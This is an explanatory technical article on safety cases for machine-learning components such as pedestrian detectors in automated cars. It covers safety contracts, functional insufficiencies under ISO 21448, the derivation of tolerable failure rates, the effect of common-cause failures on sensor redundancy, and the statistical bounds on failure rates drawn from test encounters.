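# Safety arguments for machine-learning components: measuring the failure rate and examining the insufficiencies

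## What a safety argument for a machine-learning component has to show

A machine-learning component is a trained model, together with the processing before and after it, that performs one function inside a larger system. The usual example is the pedestrian detector in an automated car, which takes in camera images and outputs the positions of people. If the detector misses someone, the car may not brake. Before the car goes on sale, its maker has to give grounds for believing that this will happen rarely enough. The maker usually does this with a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is a structured, reviewable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

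A safety case breaks a top claim into smaller claims and supports the smallest of these with evidence such as test reports and analyses. The assumptions are also part of the case, because a detector that is safe in a car park at walking pace may be dangerous on a motorway. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, if evidence supports every claim and the evidence rests on factual, objective data.

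Much of the evidence for conventional software comes from checking the code against a specification. Engineers write down what the program must do and refine this into requirements for each unit of code. They cannot write such a specification for a trained model. For example, nobody can write down, for every arrangement of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning for the task. They supply labelled examples instead, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the labels well enough. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification of correct outputs feasible only for the most trivial applications.

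Inspecting the finished product is not enough to show that a machine-learning component is safe. Static analysis can find a division by zero or a bad pointer in the software that runs the model, but a model that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign may have no such defect. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) likewise judge that safety methods relying on design documents or code are ill-suited to components that learn their behaviour from data.

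### From faults to insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, covers malfunctions, where a system departs from its intended behaviour because, for example, a memory chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake. ISO (2011) stated in the scope of the first edition, since withdrawn, that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems. The current series is still based on the assumption that the intended function is safe as long as the system carries it out correctly.

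A car with a camera-based detector can fail to register the person in front of it even when every chip and every line of code works as designed. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards of this kind (ISO, 2022). Its introduction gives as example causes a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that is not robust to changes in sensor input or weather. It names machine learning as a technology for which these causes are particularly important.

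The standard's central term is functional insufficiency (here simply insufficiency), a weakness that contributes to hazardous behaviour once certain circumstances activate it. The weakness may lie in the specification, for instance when its writers forgot an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as with a sensor of limited range. The circumstance that activates it is called a triggering condition. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is a particular view of a particular sign. Testing can therefore run for a long time without revealing an insufficiency if its triggering condition never occurs. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the resulting task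 as identifying as many triggering conditions as possible, so that engineers can deal with them, and keeping the unknown remainder small.

ISO distinguishes insufficiencies from systematic faults because the countermeasures differ, though it grants that an insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault. A trained model's tendency to overlook people in dark clothing can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, as a programming error can, and some of it will probably remain after retraining. The safety argument then has to establish how much is tolerable. ISO 21448 has two further terms for this. An acceptance criterion expresses the absence of unreasonable risk, such as a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value used to argue that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous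 behaviour. One criterion may need several targets.

ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles and leaves deliberate attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. Burton and Herd think the concepts in ISO 21448 apply well beyond driving, and ISO/PAS 8800, a later document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on them. In July 2026, an ISO revision of the standard was at the working-draft stage.

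### The safety contract

If nobody can specify the right output for every input, the argument needs some other statement of what "safe" means for the component. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, took one from software design, where each part of a system carries a contract: whenever the inputs meet certain assumptions, the output meets certain guarantees. Two years later Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, put the idea into symbols. They began with the ideal of conventional verification, $M(i) = S(i)$ for every input $i$, meaning that the model $M$ always returns what the specification $S$ prescribes. They then replaced it with a weaker condition, which Burton's later papers write as

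$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs, $A(i)$ means that input $i$ meets the assumptions, and $G(i, M(i))$ means that the output for that input meets the guarantees. The formula no longer requires a single correct answer, so a detector may draw its box a few pixels to the left of the pedestrian and still satisfy the contract.

Most of the work is in specifying $A$ and $G$. Burton's example of a superficial requirement is "detect a pedestrian in the road". Turning this into a contract means deciding what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many images in a row it may get wrong before the car does something unsafe. Each safety goal can need its own guarantees. For example, the detector must miss few pedestrians to avoid collisions, and must report few that aren't there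 to avoid needless emergency stops.

Under the formula, a component cannot break the contract on an input that violates the assumptions, whatever its output. A developer can therefore make the contract easier to satisfy by assuming more, such as daylight, a clean lens and pedestrians in full view. The wider safety case has to show separately that these assumptions hold in operation and that the guarantees are strong enough to keep the whole vehicle safe. Burton sets both questions aside to concentrate on the component.

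Taken literally, the contract is still out of reach. One counterexample refutes it, and every realistic detector has counterexamples. Burton accordingly moves to a probabilistic form:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

$P(i)$ is the probability that input $i$ occurs in real operation, and the distribution $P$ is the operational profile. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that meet the assumptions. The numerator includes only those inputs for which the output also meets the guarantees. The fraction is the probability that the component fulfils its contract on an input that meets the assumptions. It must reach the acceptance criterion $AC$, written here as a minimum success rate. One minus the fraction is the failure rate.

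Burton holds that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution $P$ for a task as open as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation whose quality depends on how well the sample matches $P$. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and the actual rate the "assurance gap".

### From cause to harm

Knowing how a failure comes about helps us reason about that gap. Burton adapts an older model from dependable computing, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state and the erroneous state leads to a failure. For example, the developers of a pedestrian detector might collect few training images of people standing behind parked cars (the cause). As a result, the model relies heavily on seeing legs (the insufficiency). When a parked car hides a person's legs (the triggering condition), the model doesn't draw a box around that person (the error).

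The error does not necessarily reach the component's output, because the component also contains post-processing, perhaps a tracker that carries earlier detections over short gaps. If the tracker had already registered the person, it fills the gap. If the person has been half hidden from the start, the tracker has no earlier detection to carry over, so the component's output breaks the contract and the component has failed.

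In ISO's model, the missed detection then leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, either by itself or together with a shortfall elsewhere, such as a radar that also missed the person. That behaviour causes harm only if the situation makes it dangerous and nobody regains control in time. The machine-learning model's error rate, the component's failure rate and the accident rate are therefore different quantities, and using one to support a claim about another requires an argument about the steps that connect them.

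### Two arguments about one detector

An invented example shows the two main ways of arguing. Suppose that the detector's contract requires it to find every pedestrian who is within 30 metres and at least half visible, and that the acceptance criterion is success in 99.5 per cent of encounters. The developers record 10,000 encounters and count 20 misses. The measured success rate is 99.8 per cent, so the component passes, leaving aside the statistical uncertainty of the count. This argument, called direct measurement, infers the failure rate in operation from the failures on a test sample.

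Now suppose that 15 of the 20 misses occurred in 100 encounters in which a parked car hid the person's legs. The detector misses 15 per cent of such people and almost nobody else. These encounters made up 1 per cent of the total on the test routes. If the car goes into service in a district where cars line every kerb and such encounters make up 10 per cent, the change in operational profile raises the failure rate from 0.2 to about 1.5 per cent, and the same detector no longer meets its criterion.

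An argument from insufficiencies would start from the suspicion that the detector misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. The developers would cover people's legs in a set of test images and measure how far recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds) drops. They would then have to show that the drop stays within a tolerable bound, or that another sensor catches the people the camera misses. A change of district would affect this argument less, because it deals with the weakness directly. But it covers only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for, and measuring the size of a weakness does not by itself give a failure rate.

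Burton, Gauerhof and their colleagues looked for this weakness in SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network, which they trained on CityPersons, a set of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. They searched the network for feature maps, its internal responses to particular visual patterns, that react to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten feature maps they list were active on the lower body in 80 to 85 per cent of cases when it was visible, and in 5 to 25 per cent when it was masked. Burton and colleagues point out that counting misses and false alarms would not have shown what each prediction was based on.

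The experiment is weaker evidence of danger. It recorded activity inside the network, and a response to legs can be expected to fade when the legs are covered. In one published image, the network still detects a woman whose lower half the researchers had covered. A developer can use the result to decide what to test next, but still has to measure how often the dependence on legs causes the network to miss a pedestrian.

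### Four categories of evidence

The 2019 paper already allowed several measurements, each with its own target, to jointly support the claim about the contract. In 2022 Burton sorted the possible evidence into four categories by its place in the causal chain. The categories are best identified by name, because their numbering varies between publications.

Direct measurement estimates how often the component as a whole breaks its contract. The evaluation of insufficiencies examines the model inside the component, including how its errors are spread over the input space, whether it performs adequately in every relevant class of situation, and how large a disturbance it tolerates before its output changes. Operation-time measures aim to keep the model's errors from causing component failures. They include monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs, plausibility checks on the output and redundant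 calculations from radar data. Developers judge these measures by diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that they catch. Design-time measures address the causes of the errors through better training data, a different architecture or a narrower set of operating conditions.

Burton writes the combined inference as a formula, which in simplified notation reads

$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n} \left( E_k \ge VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k \ge DC_k \right) \;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; 1 - \lambda \ge AC$$

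The premises are that, for each property $k$, the measured value $E_k$ reaches its validation target $VT_k$, and the share $OT_k$ of the corresponding errors caught by operation-time measures reaches the required coverage $DC_k$. The reader is meant to infer from these premises that the failure rate $\lambda$ is low enough. The subscript on the arrow stands for "inductive", meaning that the premises make the conclusion credible without proving it. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith", which the choice of evidence should make as small as possible.

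Burton thinks that none of the four categories is usually enough to support the argument alone. Tests cannot cover every possible input, and because failures cluster around triggering conditions, a good average over the tested inputs may not hold for the rest. Measurements of single properties help only if those properties have been shown to correlate with safety-relevant failures. A monitor's coverage means little until the developers know which errors it has to catch, and there may be no effective monitor for some missed pedestrians. The benefit of better training data shows up only in the other measurements. Burton therefore calls for a "holistic consideration" in which the results from one category strengthen the assumptions of another. For example, if plausibility checks reliably remove phantom pedestrians, developers can tune the model to miss fewer real ones and accept more false alarms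 in return.

This case is reasoned from the causal model. Burton's worked example, a pedestrian detector, leaves the decisive parameters open, including the required detection rate and the number of images in a sequence, so it cannot show that the combination would succeed in practice. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, who are outside Burton's group, support the negative half of the case. In *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, they also find overall accuracy insufficient for arguing safety and ask for a rigorous assessment of what causes the deviations. Burton is cautious about the positive half. Developers repeat the four kinds of work until the argument is convincing, and Burton expects that for many applications it will not be unless they restrict the situations in which the component has to work or accept that the component will sometimes be unavailable.

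## Defining a failure and setting the tolerable rate

Burton and colleagues wrote the safety contract for their pedestrian detector with letters in place of numbers. For example, it limits the people missed in each image to FN per cent. Nobody can test a detector against the contract until someone fills in the numbers.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets numerical requirements for a detector in one situation, a car approaching a British pedestrian crossing in daylight at up to 60 km/h. It derives them from a requirement on the whole vehicle, which must stop if someone is crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within one metre of it, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. The camera takes 30 images per second, and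 the detector may not miss any one person in more than 1 of 5 images.

These numbers depend mostly on factors outside the detector. Gauerhof and colleagues allow 1 miss in 5 because the component after the detector ignores changes that last only one image. They chose 50 metres as the distance the car needs to stop comfortably if it loses 20 km/h every second. But a car braking at that rate from 60 km/h stops in three seconds and about 25 metres. The other 25 metres are in effect a margin of 1.5 seconds for recognising the person and reacting. A car with a different top speed or tracker would need different numbers, even with the same detector.

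The rule on misses could apply to any five consecutive images or to the average over a longer sequence. If it applies to the average, it permits 20 consecutive misses in 100 images, and the car travels 11 metres during those misses. Burton and Herd avoid this ambiguity with the wording "within any sequence of N images". Gauerhof's requirements for the detector also set no limit on occlusion, so it is unclear whether missing a person who is 90% hidden counts as a failure.

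A definition of failure must also make clear what counts as a detection. According to *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), engineers usually translate "proper detection" into a machine-learning metric informally, and the resulting ambiguity can cause severe safety problems. Benchmarks commonly accept a predicted box if its overlap with the labelled box (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together) is at least 50 per cent. A box around only the left half of a pedestrian and a box twice as wide as the pedestrian, with the whole person inside, both reach that value. A car that steers around the first box may hit the person, whereas the second box only leaves the car less room to drive.

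The paper therefore calls a detection safe only if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled one. This rule alone would accept a box as large as the image, so the predicted box also needs a size limit. For the boxes in their data, Gauerhof and colleagues allow the predicted box to be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that holds the whole person.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

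A detector attaches a confidence value to each box it draws around an object, and its developers choose the threshold above which the car uses the box. Average precision, the most common benchmark score, summarises performance over all thresholds by averaging precision (the share of reported objects that are real) over different levels of recall (the share of real objects that are reported). But the car runs at one threshold, and the score does not show how many people the detector misses at that threshold.

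The log-average miss rate, which Gauerhof and colleagues report for their own detector, has the same drawback. It averages the share of missed pedestrians over settings that produce different numbers of false alarms. Their overall rate was 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, but it was 8 per cent for fully visible people between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 62 per cent for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall who were more than three-quarters hidden. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many small and hidden people the test images contain.

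None of these percentages shows whether the detector meets the contract, which is expressed in metres and sequences of images. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the 1-in-5 rule because they lacked the processing chain for it. Si, Krini and colleagues also find that computer vision's quality criteria do not cover safety, and construct separate reliability functions for pedestrian detection.

A definition of failure can instead start from what the car does with the output. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a detector that must find a stopped car ahead. The tracker that uses its output drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Only misses inside a defined region of interest count as hazardous. Under this definition, a detector that misses every parked car outside the region could still be safe for this purpose,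 although its benchmark score would be poor.

### Images, encounters and hours

We can infer little about safety from a detector's miss rate per image until we know how the misses cluster. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are scattered, the tracker fills in nearly all of them and the car detects everyone. If they all fall on the same people, one pedestrian in ten is never detected, even though the rate per image is the same.

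Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to get from one unit to the other and where the step can go wrong. The example is a system that warns pilots who taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of taxi operations. The detector gets 12 images of each sign, and the post-processing confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The system therefore overlooks the sign if 7 or more images fail. If each image fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of this is

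$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{m=7}^{12} \binom{12}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{12-m}$$

The sum reaches the assessment's permitted value at $p \approx 0.124$. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a detector that fails on one image in ten would be good enough. At that rate the sum is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the permitted value.

But successive images of one sign are not independent, because a sign that is dirty in the first image is also dirty in the twelfth. In the extreme case the detector succeeds or fails on all 12 images together, and one that meets the required failure rate of 0.1 per image misses one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai concedes that the assumption does not hold and defends it only as a way to set requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic, correlated sequences. That defence works only if they verify the rate per sign as well as the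 rate per image.

The encounter is therefore the better unit for missed objects. Accident statistics are usually given per hour or per kilometre, so developers also need to know how often encounters occur. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a million encounters fails $10^{-5}$ times per hour in a city with ten encounters per hour, and $10^{-7}$ times per hour on a road with one encounter every ten hours.

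*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) makes a related distinction between brief events and continuous tasks. It describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For brief events, such as another car cutting in, the method multiplies the frequency of the event by the probability that the system fails during it. For continuous tasks, such as following a truck, it uses a failure rate per hour. Phantom pedestrians fit the hourly rate better, because a detector can report one at any moment and not only during a countable event.

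### How safe the whole system has to be

A component's tolerable failure rate derives from a target for the whole system, which can be chosen using several principles. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes three of these principles from a railway standard and applies them to automated driving on motorways.

The most familiar principle is that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces, in this case a human driver. A German government ethics commission went further and required that automated driving promise to reduce harm. Werling and colleagues express this "positive risk balance" by requiring that, for each level of injury, the system's hourly rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than one stay below the human rate. In their illustration, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in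 a billion hours, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour before the safety factor. Crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count.

The human reference rate can change. If the maker excludes conditions in which people often crash, the human rate for the remaining conditions falls and the target becomes stricter. Junietz and colleagues expect the same effect when conventional cars become safer. A comparison of totals can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, for instance if automated cars kill fewer occupants but more pedestrians. This matters because people in the research that Junietz and colleagues review accept far higher risks when they choose the activity than when the risk is imposed on them.

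The principle "as low as reasonably practicable" prohibits running a system whose risk is above an upper limit and requires no further effort once the risk is below a lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonable given the cost. Junietz and colleagues quote about $10^{-4}$ deaths per person per year for the upper limit, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and $10^{-7}$ for the lower, the chance of being struck by lightning. The limits differ by a factor of 1,000, so the principle doesn't provide a single number to test against, but it does require the developer to justify each measure left out.

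Minimum endogenous mortality gives a numerical limit. A single technical system may add at most one-twentieth to the minimum death rate, which occurs at about the age of ten. Werling and colleagues start from a minimum of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per year and obtain $10^{-5}$ per year, or $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour for someone who uses the car 400 hours a year. Junietz and colleagues use more recent mortality rates and obtain $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per year, or about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour for the same use. The change in mortality rates alone makes the limit four times stricter.

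For a product that replaces human driving, comparison with human drivers seems the most natural starting point, and minimum endogenous mortality can serve as a check on the risk to any one person. Junietz and colleagues warn that developers cannot prove statistically before release that a system meets any of these levels, and that the public may reject a system that meets them.

All these targets refer to injuries or deaths, and a missed pedestrian is neither. Werling and colleagues make the conversion for brief events with a product of four factors:

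$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \cdot p_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot p_{\text{collision}} \cdot p_{\text{injury}}$$

In one of their examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. A car that fails to react always hits it, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If the developers allow $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour for this scenario, the system may fail in at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$ of the encounters. The same formula also shows which risks need no countermeasure. In another of their examples, a tree falls into the gap between two cars in a traffic jam. They estimate that this would cause $6 \times 10^{-10}$ severe injuries per hour even if the system never reacted, which they accept. The rates of harm summed over all scenarios must stay within the overall target.

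### Integrity levels instead of rates

Safety engineers have traditionally not assigned failure rates to software. As Pai explains, aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and instead prescribe rigour in development. The more severe the consequences of a failure, the higher the "development assurance level" and the stricter the process. Numerical targets apply only to hardware. The reason, according to Werling and colleagues, is that no broadly accepted method exists for validating software reliability statistically, so the industry relies on practices that worked in past projects.

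IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, connects the two approaches by giving each safety level a range of failure rates and a set of recommended methods. The highest level corresponds to between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, and the lowest to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. ISO 26262 omits the explicit rate. Under that standard, engineers classify how often a situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be, then look up the resulting level, from A to D, in a table. The partly blocked lane gets only level B, the second lowest, although the system may fail in no more than one in two million encounters.

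This practice suits errors that careful work can remove, but we cannot tell from an integrity level how many pedestrians a trained model will still miss. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on artificial intelligence in cars, does not vary its methods by integrity level, according to Werling and colleagues.

A finished model always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are as systematic as any programming error. Pai argues that they still have a probability, because the inputs arrive at random. Pai expects aviation authorities to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for machine-learning components. Requiring both seems right for cars too, since the program that runs the model can still contain ordinary programming errors.

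### The component's share

A camera that misses a pedestrian does no harm if something else catches the error in time. The developers can therefore allow the camera a higher failure rate than the system, provided that they know the diagnostic coverage of the other measures. They need it separately for each class of error. If the camera makes errors of class $k$ with probability $p_k$ per encounter, and the other measures catch a share $DC_k$ of them, then with $N$ encounters per hour the hazardous rate is

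$$\lambda = N \sum_k p_k \,(1 - DC_k)$$

An emergency-braking system called SMIRK shows why the classes matter. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) requires the camera component to identify a pedestrian whenever the radar calculates that a collision with the corresponding object is less than four seconds away. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the requirement does not apply to the camera. Under such a requirement, the radar cannot make up for the camera's misses, because a second sensor can do that only if it can trigger the brakes by itself.

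SMIRK also has a monitor that rejects camera inputs unlike the training data, to prevent braking for phantom pedestrians. The monitor's coverage counts towards false alarms but is zero for missed pedestrians. It may even cause more misses by rejecting a real person who looks unusual. Catching a failure also counts only if it happens early enough for the car to stop.

In an invented example, a car has a radar that can brake independently of the camera. The goal is at most $10^{-7}$ hazardous misses per hour, and the car has 10 critical encounters per hour, so it may miss at most $10^{-8}$ of the people it encounters. If the radar misses 1 in 1,000 of the people whom the camera misses, its coverage is 99.9 per cent, and the camera may miss $10^{-5}$ of the people, or one in 100,000. Without the radar, the camera could miss at most one in 100 million.

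This allowance depends on the radar working well when the camera fails. Suppose 1 per cent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, such as a van that hides the pedestrian from both.

| Camera misses | Per encounter | Radar also misses | Hazardous misses per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shared cause | $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000 | $9.9 \times 10^{-9}$ |
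| With a shared cause | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | all | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Total | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 1.1 per cent | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The result is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ hazardous misses per hour, about 11 times the goal. A better radar would hardly help, because even if it failed only through the shared cause, the rate would be 10 times the goal. The developers would have to make the camera 11 times better or deal with the shared cause, for instance by slowing the car beside parked vans. Even if the shared cause accounted for only 0.1 per cent of the camera's misses, the rate would still be twice the goal.

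Tests of the radar alone would not reveal the problem, because the shared cause occurs in only one encounter in ten million, while the radar misses one pedestrian in 1,000 for other reasons. The coverage has to be measured on encounters in which the camera failed, and these are very hard to collect because they make up only one in 100,000.

### Two-out-of-three voting

Werling and colleagues use redundancy to reduce testing. In their introductory example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. An error in one sensor alone cannot cause a missed pedestrian or a needless stop. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

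An estimate of zero for the first sensor would be too optimistic, so they add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. This is the average that results if, before the test, every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. The estimates are $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

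The developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box. Werling and colleagues conclude that the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. The counts are illustrative, and they warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, so BMW did not measure this reduction in practice.

Nearly all of the saving comes from the assumption of independence. Suppose some condition blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The vote then fails at a rate of about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the calculated value. The 1,000 test encounters would probably not reveal the condition, because there is a 90 per cent chance that it would not occur in any of them. Showing that the rate of such a condition is below $10^{-5}$ by counting failures alone would take about as many encounters as the black-box test,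 so the argument needs other grounds for independence.

Werling and colleagues offer some support for treating failures of the three channels as independent. The sensors work on different physical principles, and the developers train the channels on separate data sets. They also stage encounters on a test track, varying conditions such as speed, rain and the position of the other vehicle to find which affect several sensors at once. This is more efficient than waiting for coincidences in traffic, but it can only reveal influences that somebody thought to vary. Reliability engineers also have formulas that assume a certain share of failures is common to all channels, but that share is difficult to estimate when failures are rare, as Werling and colleagues note.

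They call independence an assumption of a "first analysis", and their later examples do not assume it. Radar and lidar both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background, so they may miss it at the same time. In a fuller simulation of the partly blocked lane, each channel again has 0, 1 or 2 outright misses in 1,000 trials, but the model also includes late detections. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to brake. The simulated rate of severe or fatal injuries is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined.

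In this example, the developers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, rather than adding a fourth sensor. They do this because fleet data show that vehicles usually block the lane in this way when traffic in the next lane is congested. They set the limit so that the total risk stays within the target.

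## Measuring the failure rate on a test sample

Once developers have a contract and a tolerable failure rate, they freeze the component, draw test inputs in the way that inputs arise in operation, and count the failures. From that count they calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate and compare it with the tolerable rate.

Freezing applies to everything that affects the output, including the model's weights, the confidence threshold and the tracker. Changing any of them produces a component that nobody has tested. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a company would have to redesign its car after a fatal failure in road tests, which could make the earlier data obsolete. A perception component is easier to retest than a whole car because developers can replay recorded sensor data through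 the new version, as long as they did not use the same recordings to train or tune it.

Burton estimates the failure rate as the share of failures among the test inputs that meet the contract's assumptions, so the sample has to match the operational profile. He also recommends testing edge cases, because a test set should be able to reveal failures. These aims conflict because mixing 1,000 deliberately difficult encounters into 10,000 random ones raises the measured rate even though the rate in operation hasn't changed. Developers should keep the difficult cases in a separate set or give them less weight in the calculation.

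To count failures, developers need to know the right answer for each input. For a pedestrian detector, they can search a recording for pedestrians it missed. The right answer is harder to determine when a component's output changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been needless. Developers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on the model they use for the reconstruction.

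### Passing without a failure

Suppose that a component fails in each encounter with probability $p$, independently of the other encounters. The probability that it gets through $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, developers need a test so long that a component with rate $p$ would pass it at most one time in twenty:

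$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The table shows the rule applied to three targets, with driving times calculated at ten encounters per hour, as in the earlier city example.

| Target per encounter | Failure-free encounters | Driving time | One car driving non-stop |
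|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 299 | 30 hours | just over a day |
| $10^{-5}$ | about 300,000 | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | about 300 million | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that the component is safe. Requiring 99 per cent confidence raises the number of encounters to $4.6/p$. According to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. This takes only $0.7/p$ encounters, but a component exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

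The rule gives the shortest test that can support the claim, and a component that meets its target can easily fail it. If the true rate is half the target, the component has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through $3/p$ encounters without a failure. Developers can raise this chance by planning a longer test that tolerates a few failures. For a target of $10^{-5}$, the options are:

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate |
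|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1.70 million | 77% | over 99% |

The developers must choose a row of the table before they start testing. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 474,000 encounters, they give an unsafe component a second chance to pass, and the risk of accepting it is higher than 5 per cent. The table also shows that a team whose component is ten times better than required can plan a short test with some confidence, while a team whose component is only twice as good as required needs over a million encounters and may still fail.

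### When the test record contains failures

Most test records of machine-learning components contain failures. Take a record of 40,000 encounters with 39,800 passes and 200 failures. The measured rate is 0.5 per cent, but a component with a somewhat higher true rate could have produced the same record by luck. The exact binomial bound is the rate at which 200 or fewer failures would occur in only 5 per cent of such tests. It solves

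$$\sum_{m=0}^{200} \binom{40000}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{40000-m} = 0.05$$

and comes to about 0.56 per cent. With zero failures in place of 200, the sum shrinks to the single term $(1-p)^n$, so the zero-failure rule is a special case of this bound.

A Bayesian calculation treats the failure rate itself as uncertain. It starts with a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the test results. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the test, then after $k$ failures in $n$ encounters the rate follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

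$$p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This is the distribution Beta$(k+1,\, n-k+1)$. For the record above it is Beta$(201,\, 39801)$, with a mean of 0.502 per cent, and 95 per cent of it lies below 0.56 per cent. This agrees with the exact bound because that bound is the 95 per cent point of Beta$(201,\, 39800)$, which differs by a single pass. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two bounds mean different things. Given the starting distribution, the Bayesian result is a probability that the failure rate is below the bound, whereas the classical one only limits how often the test would produce a bound below the true failure rate.

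The choice of starting distribution hardly matters with 200 failures. Jeffreys' distribution, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, also gives 0.56 per cent. The choice matters a great deal when there are no failures. After 300,000 failure-free encounters, the uniform distribution gives a bound of $10^{-5}$ and Jeffreys' distribution gives a bound of $6.4 \times 10^{-6}$. Developers should therefore fix and justify the starting distribution before they see the results.

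A component that fails in 200 of 40,000 encounters passes if the limit is 0.6 per cent, but not if it is 0.5 per cent, because the measured rate equals that limit and leaves no margin for statistical uncertainty. More testing would help only if the true rate were below 0.5 per cent. The invented detector in the first section also had a limit of 0.5 per cent. Its 20 misses in 10,000 encounters give an upper bound of 0.29 per cent, so it would still have passed with the statistical uncertainty included.

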